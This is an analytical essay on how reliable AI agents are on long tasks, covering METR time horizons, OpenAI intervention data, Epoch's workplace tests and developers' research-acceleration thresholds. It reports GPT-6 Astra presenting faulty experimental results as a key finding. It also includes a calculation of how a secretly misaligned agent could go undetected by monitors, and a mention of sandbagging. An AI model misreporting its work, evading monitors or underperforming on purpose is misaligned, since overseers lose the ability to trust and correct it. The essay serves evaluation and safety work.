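If the updated method still leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, this can also make success rates seem to fall less steeply as tasks get longer. Suppose agents complete 21 of 100 long tasks, and 40 of the 79 failures leave no clear evidence of how they ended. Leaving out those 40 raises the measured success rate from 21% to 35%. The omission would matter most if unclear endings were more common on long tasks than on short ones.

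Length may also be a weak guide to difficulty in paid work. METR's note on limitations mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs that OpenAI used to test its models. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price didn't correlate with the models' success rate, and the note's author still doesn't know why. The plateau that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is a less likely explanation, because it ends at 30 minutes.

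One bias works in the opposite direction and could make reliability appear to fall more steeply with task length than it does. Researchers have more opportunities to interrupt a longer task, including for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance, so unassisted success would fall with length even if agents never made mistakes.

OpenAI's figures have too many possible explanations to show whether the hazard rate falls during a task. But they are evidence against the simplest forecast, which compounds an average success rate on short tasks. In October that forecast would have been 14 percentage points too low.

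### Are real horizons thirty times shorter?

The writer Ramez Naam used company data to challenge the time-horizon trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the length of task that models should complete with 80% success, judging by METR's results, with the length they manage inside two AI companies. The expected horizons are 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those observed at Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times the observed ones, respectively.

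Naam's company data come from OpenAI's November report and the model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The METR time horizons in the comparison are estimates, converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. The next table assumes that the tasks in each band take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the bands' geometric midpoints, and uses a Weibull and a logistic curve that each pass through the two success rates. Where the curves disagree, the table gives both results.

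| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 35 or 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 3 or 13 minutes | 10 or 16 minutes |

METR's leading 50% horizon in November was about 40 hours, or 18 times the October figure. METR's 80% horizons have typically been one-sixth to one-quarter as long as its 50% horizons, so the matching 80% horizon would be between 6.7 and 10 hours. That is 24 to 62 times the 80% horizon in the table, so Naam's ratio of 33 is plausible.

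The ratio is larger at 80% success because success on OpenAI's work falls so slowly as tasks get longer. It is also less certain, because an 80% horizon of 10 or 16 minutes is far below the two bands of task length used to calculate it. Both curves put success on half-hour tasks at around 70%. If difficulty on OpenAI's work levelled off below 30 minutes, as it does on METR's tasks, success would stay near 70% down to two-minute tasks. The 80% horizon would then be under two minutes and the ratio would be in the hundreds. Settling this would require success rates for shorter delegated tasks.

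Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The rough check is inconclusive, because the 80% horizon in the table tripled from March to October under the Weibull curve but grew by only 30% under the logistic one. The 50% horizon doubled every 3.7 to 5 months, close to METR's recent figure of 3.6 months.

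For forecasting, the current size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If it stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, delegated work would reach any given horizon about 18 months after METR's tasks at METR's current pace. If the gap is growing, real work is on a slower trend and the delay would keep getting longer.

A large part of the gap could come from differences between the two measures:

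- OpenAI counts a task as unassisted only if nobody stepped in. METR's agents work without a supervisor, so nobody can interrupt a run that would have succeeded.
- METR mostly uses isolated tasks that require no knowledge of an existing codebase. Researchers at a company work with large internal systems and unwritten conventions.
- METR's note on limitations says that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own staff, the same piece of work would count as shorter.

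Errors in the human times can't fully explain the factor of 33. Even the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler found for a large systematic error would leave a ratio of about 14.

Gaps this large are not unusual between different kinds of work. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for vision-based computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. It also mentions that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. In OpenAI's own data, monitoring and inference code would also have very different horizons if OpenAI measured them separately.

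METR's charts can therefore be accurate for METR's tasks but a poor guide to how much work a company can delegate. Naam's comparison is good evidence that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily take over a week of company research, but weaker evidence that METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow is wrong.

### Work that calls for judgment

Some of the gap may arise because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies can use any such task for reinforcement learning. METR notes that a benchmark will therefore tend to overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

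For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that rely on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These failures are hard to reconcile with a single horizon for all research work. If designing a useful evaluation took a person 40 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed about half the time, and the chance of five failures in a row would be only 3%. However, a result of zero doesn't show how far the models fell short, so it can't be the starting point for a separate trend. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended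 tasks.

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first full round, in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, using a list of requirements for each task. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

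A score of 65% is much further from automation than it sounds, because work is ready to use only if it meets every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently 65% of the time, its chance of meeting all ten is 1.3%. At 90% per requirement, the chance rises to 35%, and reaching 50% takes just over 93% per requirement. These probabilities multiply as they do for steps, although real requirements are unlikely to be independent. Hong and colleagues say a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a human employee had submitted it.

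In one of the failures, a single bad decision spoiled otherwise competent work. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The missing answers were a clear sign of a faulty setup, but GPT-6 Astra presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. A higher success rate on the remaining steps wouldn't have saved the experiment, and there was no automatic test to reject the conclusion.

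The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work where they had to infer a standard from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style, whereas a human designer's version was clean and simple. This matches the pattern in METR's judgment tasks, although both organisations tested only a few tasks drawn from their own specialised work.

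In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

However, average scores can hide progress on individual tasks. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once agents can do it, its average may barely move while the amount of automated work grows. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over more tasks one at a time, as its output on each becomes good enough.

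AI agents have recently improved much faster at paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on 240 real projects in 23 fields and counts a project only if the result is at least as good as a professional's. A comment under Hong and colleagues' article cites the index's October 2025 figure, when the best agent could automate 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Rapid progress therefore isn't limited to tasks with automatic grading. However, a freelance project comes with a written brief and a defined product, unlike much of the work inside an organisation.

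### How long do agents run before a person steps in?

Employers can observe how long their agents run much more easily than they can measure a time horizon. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

This total combines many agents, so it doesn't measure how long any one agent runs before a person steps in. A growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. Three agents working side by side for eight hours, each needing a correction every ten minutes, produce almost the same total as one agent that runs for 24 hours without correction.

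The intervention data give a rough upper limit on how long agents work without intervention. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. If interventions occurred randomly at a constant rate, there must have been at least one for every eight hours of human-equivalent work. An agent that works seven or eight times as fast as a person does that much work in about an hour. The estimate covers only successful tasks from the first half of 2026, and failed tasks may have needed help sooner.

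Even exact figures for uninterrupted run time would be weak evidence of reliability. A faster agent has shorter runs even though it is no less reliable, and an agent stuck in a loop can run for hours. A researcher supervising four agents checks each one less often than a researcher supervising one, so the runs get longer and more mistakes go unnoticed even if the agents are the same.

The average time between interventions can also mislead because it can be longer than any run observed. Suppose ten agents each run for half an hour and people intervene twice. Dividing five hours of running by two interventions gives 2.5 hours per intervention, yet no agent ran for longer than 30 minutes. Expecting one agent to run for 2.5 hours before someone intervenes assumes that the risk of intervention stays constant well past the 30 minutes observed.

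Spending on agents is a weak measure of reliability for the same reason. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that the recent increase could reflect more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

METR also expects the remaining failures to become more complex as agents improve, so each will take a person longer to fix. Halving the number of interventions would therefore not halve the work of supervision. Suppose one agent needs an hour of help once a day, and another needs two minutes of help every hour. Over an eight-hour day, the first would take nearly four times as much of its supervisor's time.

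To estimate a hazard rate from deployed agents, a company would need to record how long each task would take a person, every intervention, and the reason for it. It would also need to check a sample of uninterrupted runs, since an unnoticed error looks the same as good work in the run-time data.

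## How reliable must an agent be before its autonomy becomes a risk?

The reliability at which an agent's autonomy becomes a risk depends partly on what happens after it fails. An agent that fails too often for any employer to use may still be dangerous if it can try again. But if one visible mistake would lead people to shut the agent down, even a 99% success rate may be too low for it to do much harm. AI research falls between these cases, because a failed attempt uses up money and checking time but rarely ends the project.

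### One success or no failures

Suppose an agent makes 20 independent attempts at something. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds and the chance that they all do.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 | No failures in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 0% |
| 20% | 99% | 0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

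Raising the success rate from 5% to 20% makes at least one success almost certain, but a perfect record remains practically impossible. Raising it from 80% to 99% hardly changes the chance of at least one success, but it makes a perfect record the usual result instead of a rare one.

Some cyberattacks belong in the middle column because the attacker may lose little from a failed attempt and may need only one success. The risk of such harms depends on the agent's success rate on tasks much longer than its 50% horizon, which varies greatly with the shape of the success curve. The next table compares a constant hazard rate with a Weibull shape *k* of 0.6 for agents with the same 50% horizon.

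| Task length | Constant hazard, one attempt | Constant hazard, 20 attempts | *k* = 0.6, one attempt | *k* = 0.6, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the 50% horizon | 6% | 72% | 20% | 99% |
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 73% |

For tasks ten times as long as the agent's time horizon, the chance of at least one success ranges from 2% to 73%, depending on which curve is used. Testing can't easily settle which curve is right, because ruling out a low success rate takes many attempts. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

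Other harmful activities would end as soon as someone noticed a failure. An agent that secretly worked against its operators for months, for example, would have to avoid attention every time it acted. Its chance of going undetected depends on its failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that people notice. If it fails 5% of the time and monitors notice a fifth of the failures, it has a 1% chance of being caught on each action and a 37% chance of getting through 100 actions. If monitors noticed four fifths of the failures, its chance of getting through 100 actions would drop below 2%, and it would have to cut its failure rate to 1.25% to get back to 37%.

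These activities require very high reliability, and error recovery helps with them less than with ordinary tasks. An agent that breaks something and repairs it may lose only a few minutes, but the fault may already have set off an alarm. A whole-task success rate counts that run as a success, so it can overstate how long the agent would go unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models (models with goals their developers didn't intend) pose a low risk, partly because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. People may still be able to undo a reversible harm they notice late, whereas an irreversible harm only has to happen once before anyone reacts.

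### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 99% figure for 20 attempts assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, because the task stays equally difficult and the model lacks the same knowledge each time. GPT-5, for example, always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others. The table shows how such differences between tasks affect the results of repeated attempts when average success on a single attempt is 20%.

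| Mix of tasks | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a 20% chance on every task | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| It always solves 10% of tasks, has a 25% chance on 40%, and never solves the other 50% | 20% | 41% | 50% |
| It has an 80% chance on a quarter of tasks and never solves the rest | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Any variation in difficulty between tasks lowers the chance of at least one success below the figure for independent attempts. It also makes a run of failures stronger evidence that the agent will fail again. If an agent has failed ten times at a task from the mix in the second row, its chance of success on the next attempt is about 1%, because it can probably never solve that task.

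Perfect records, however, become far more common. In the second row, an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20, compared with practically zero if it had a 20% chance on every task. An agent with a poor average can therefore be very reliable within a narrow range of tasks, and that may be enough for an activity that would end if someone noticed a failure.

The limit on repeated attempts is reassuring only if the harm requires success at one particular task. An attacker who can choose among many targets faces a new level of difficulty with each one. Over 20 targets drawn at random from the second row's mix, the chance of at least one success returns to 99%. It would be lower if the targets shared an obstacle, such as a skill the model lacks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculated that, on tasks with milestones, an agent that keeps its progress after a failure does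 better than one that starts again.

An evaluator who runs many tasks once each can't distinguish the rows of the table, since all of them average 20%. The evaluator has to repeat each task several times, then decide whether the real threat looks more like 20 attempts at one target or one attempt at each of 20 targets.

### What failures cost in AI research

Agents that speed up AI research could make AI more capable faster than developers can test and protect it. They don't need to succeed every time to do this. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. If the task takes *H* hours by hand, checking takes *v* hours and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the researcher spends on average

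*v* + (1 − *p*)*H*

hours. Delegating saves time whenever *p* is greater than *v*/*H*. The table gives the speed-up on an eight-hour task.

| Success rate | 15-minute check | 1-hour check | 4-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2× | 1.1× | 0.8× |
| 50% | 1.9× | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| 80% | 4.3× | 3.1× | 1.4× |
| 99% | 24× | 7.4× | 2.0× |

When checks are quick, an agent that fails half the time is already useful, so the task length at which agents succeed half the time matters. When checking takes half as long as the work, even a perfect agent can only double the researcher's speed. By this formula, an agent with the 35% unassisted success rate that OpenAI reported for four-to-eight-hour tasks would save time if checking took about two hours or less. The formula leaves out computing costs and the time spent writing instructions, and it assumes that the check catches every error. A missed error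 could cause losses far greater than the time and money the original task required.

The speed-ups also apply only to delegated work. If agents made 60% of a company's research five times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. A company could therefore nearly double the pace of its research even if no agent could run a month-long project alone.

In its note on limitations, METR says that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting an agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured speed-up more directly. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for further training a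 model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and didn't compare AI with unaided work. But METR could measure the speed-up without a success rate, because people guided the work throughout.

### How companies word their thresholds

AI developers specify in published frameworks which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the policy's threshold for AI research as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

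OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

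OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, as a research topic but sets no thresholds for it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The same day, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU and includes risk tiers for loss of control.

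The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one capability level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Reliability matters indirectly to the second level, because failed attempts and checking add to the cost.

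These AI research thresholds all describe an effect on research or compare the AI with human staff, without specifying a task length, a success rate or a step-level measure. Companies therefore don't have to decide which success rate is dangerous, and the thresholds still apply if agents start working in larger steps. But the two kinds of wording imply different levels of reliability. Agents that succeed about half the time on work that is easy to check may be enough to double the pace of research, whereas agents that fully automate a team's work must also catch and repair the failures.

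Thresholds based on effects can also give little warning, because a company can measure a doubled pace of progress only after progress has sped up. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI doesn't define what separates a "superhuman research-scientist" from today's narrow superhuman performance. It adds that in the report OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

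In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Some of Anthropic's evidence was weak, since the survey of model use it cited was small and the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators to give warning before full automation.

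### What METR's evaluations relied on

In November 2025, a time horizon could still support a conclusion about risk. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

By June 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said the tests alone couldn't show how capable the model was.

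METR then relied more on information from Anthropic. Its main evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member and background trends (METR, 2026). METR used its own tests as a supplement. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it wasn't trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

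METR's (2026) evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, followed a similar pattern. METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and its observations date from 23 September. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results evaluators can check. It based this judgment mainly on Anthropic's questionnaire answers, an interview with a researcher and a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

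That main evidence includes no time horizon. A speedrun measures how much an agent improved a result, not the longest task it can finish. The questionnaire and interview depend on what Anthropic knew and chose to share, but they cover work inside the company, which no public task suite can. The arrangement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

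METR learned much more from a separate investigation of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

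The published estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

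METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below a threshold of two, if the threshold counts only AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Anthropic's research had therefore sped up without the kind of autonomy that a very long time horizon suggests.

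Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important findings, and the public has to take it largely on trust.

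### A threshold inside the margin of error

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it is to apply even a simple numerical limit. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

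On 10 November Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in its report on Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner considers the two statements compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

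The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he points out that METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, only days before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether the factor is above or below two. A more precise time horizon wouldn't help much, because it doesn't measure how much of the company's work agents do or how long people spend checking it.

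### What step-level data reveal and hide

Step-level data could provide some of the leading indicators that METR asked for, because they show which part of a task stops an agent. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 49 steps but only 10% of the time on the other. It would complete the whole task 9.5% of the time. If a new tool raised success on the hard step to 90%, whole-task success would rise to 86%. An evaluator who had scored each step would know to watch for this improvement, which can't be identified from the 9.5% pass rate alone.

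The same data can show which improvements would make little difference. Mythos 5 sometimes chose the wrong measure of success, an error that a faster test runner or a better file editor wouldn't fix. METR's November tests also found models weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. An evaluator could therefore score choices of direction separately from coding and look for progress in those scores. Step-level records also include the visible errors that an agent later repaired, which matter for activities that would end if someone noticed a failure.

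But a low success rate per step can reassure evaluators just before agents become dangerous. The table shows what happens on a 100-step task when an agent still makes errors at 5% of steps but learns to repair more of them.

| Share of errors repaired | One attempt | At least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 8% | 81% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who tracked only the error rate would see no change, even as the chance of at least one success rose from 11% to 81%. Whole-task tests could detect the change, but with only a few attempts at each task, they could easily miss a rise in the success rate per attempt from 0.6% to 8%.

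Better checking software can produce such a jump without a new model. A low measured rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the test gave the agent fewer tools, less computing power or fewer attempts than it could have in use. Evaluators also have to consider whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, which Anthropic's August report treats as a possible route to harm. Neither whole-task nor step-level scores alone can rule out sandbagging.

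Evaluators are less likely to be falsely reassured by a low score if they compare ordinary runs with runs in which they correct every error, as Noorain and colleagues did. If success stays low even when every error is corrected, better error recovery alone is unlikely to make the agent dangerous at that task. If success rises sharply, the low score in ordinary runs offers little reassurance, because better checking tools could raise it.
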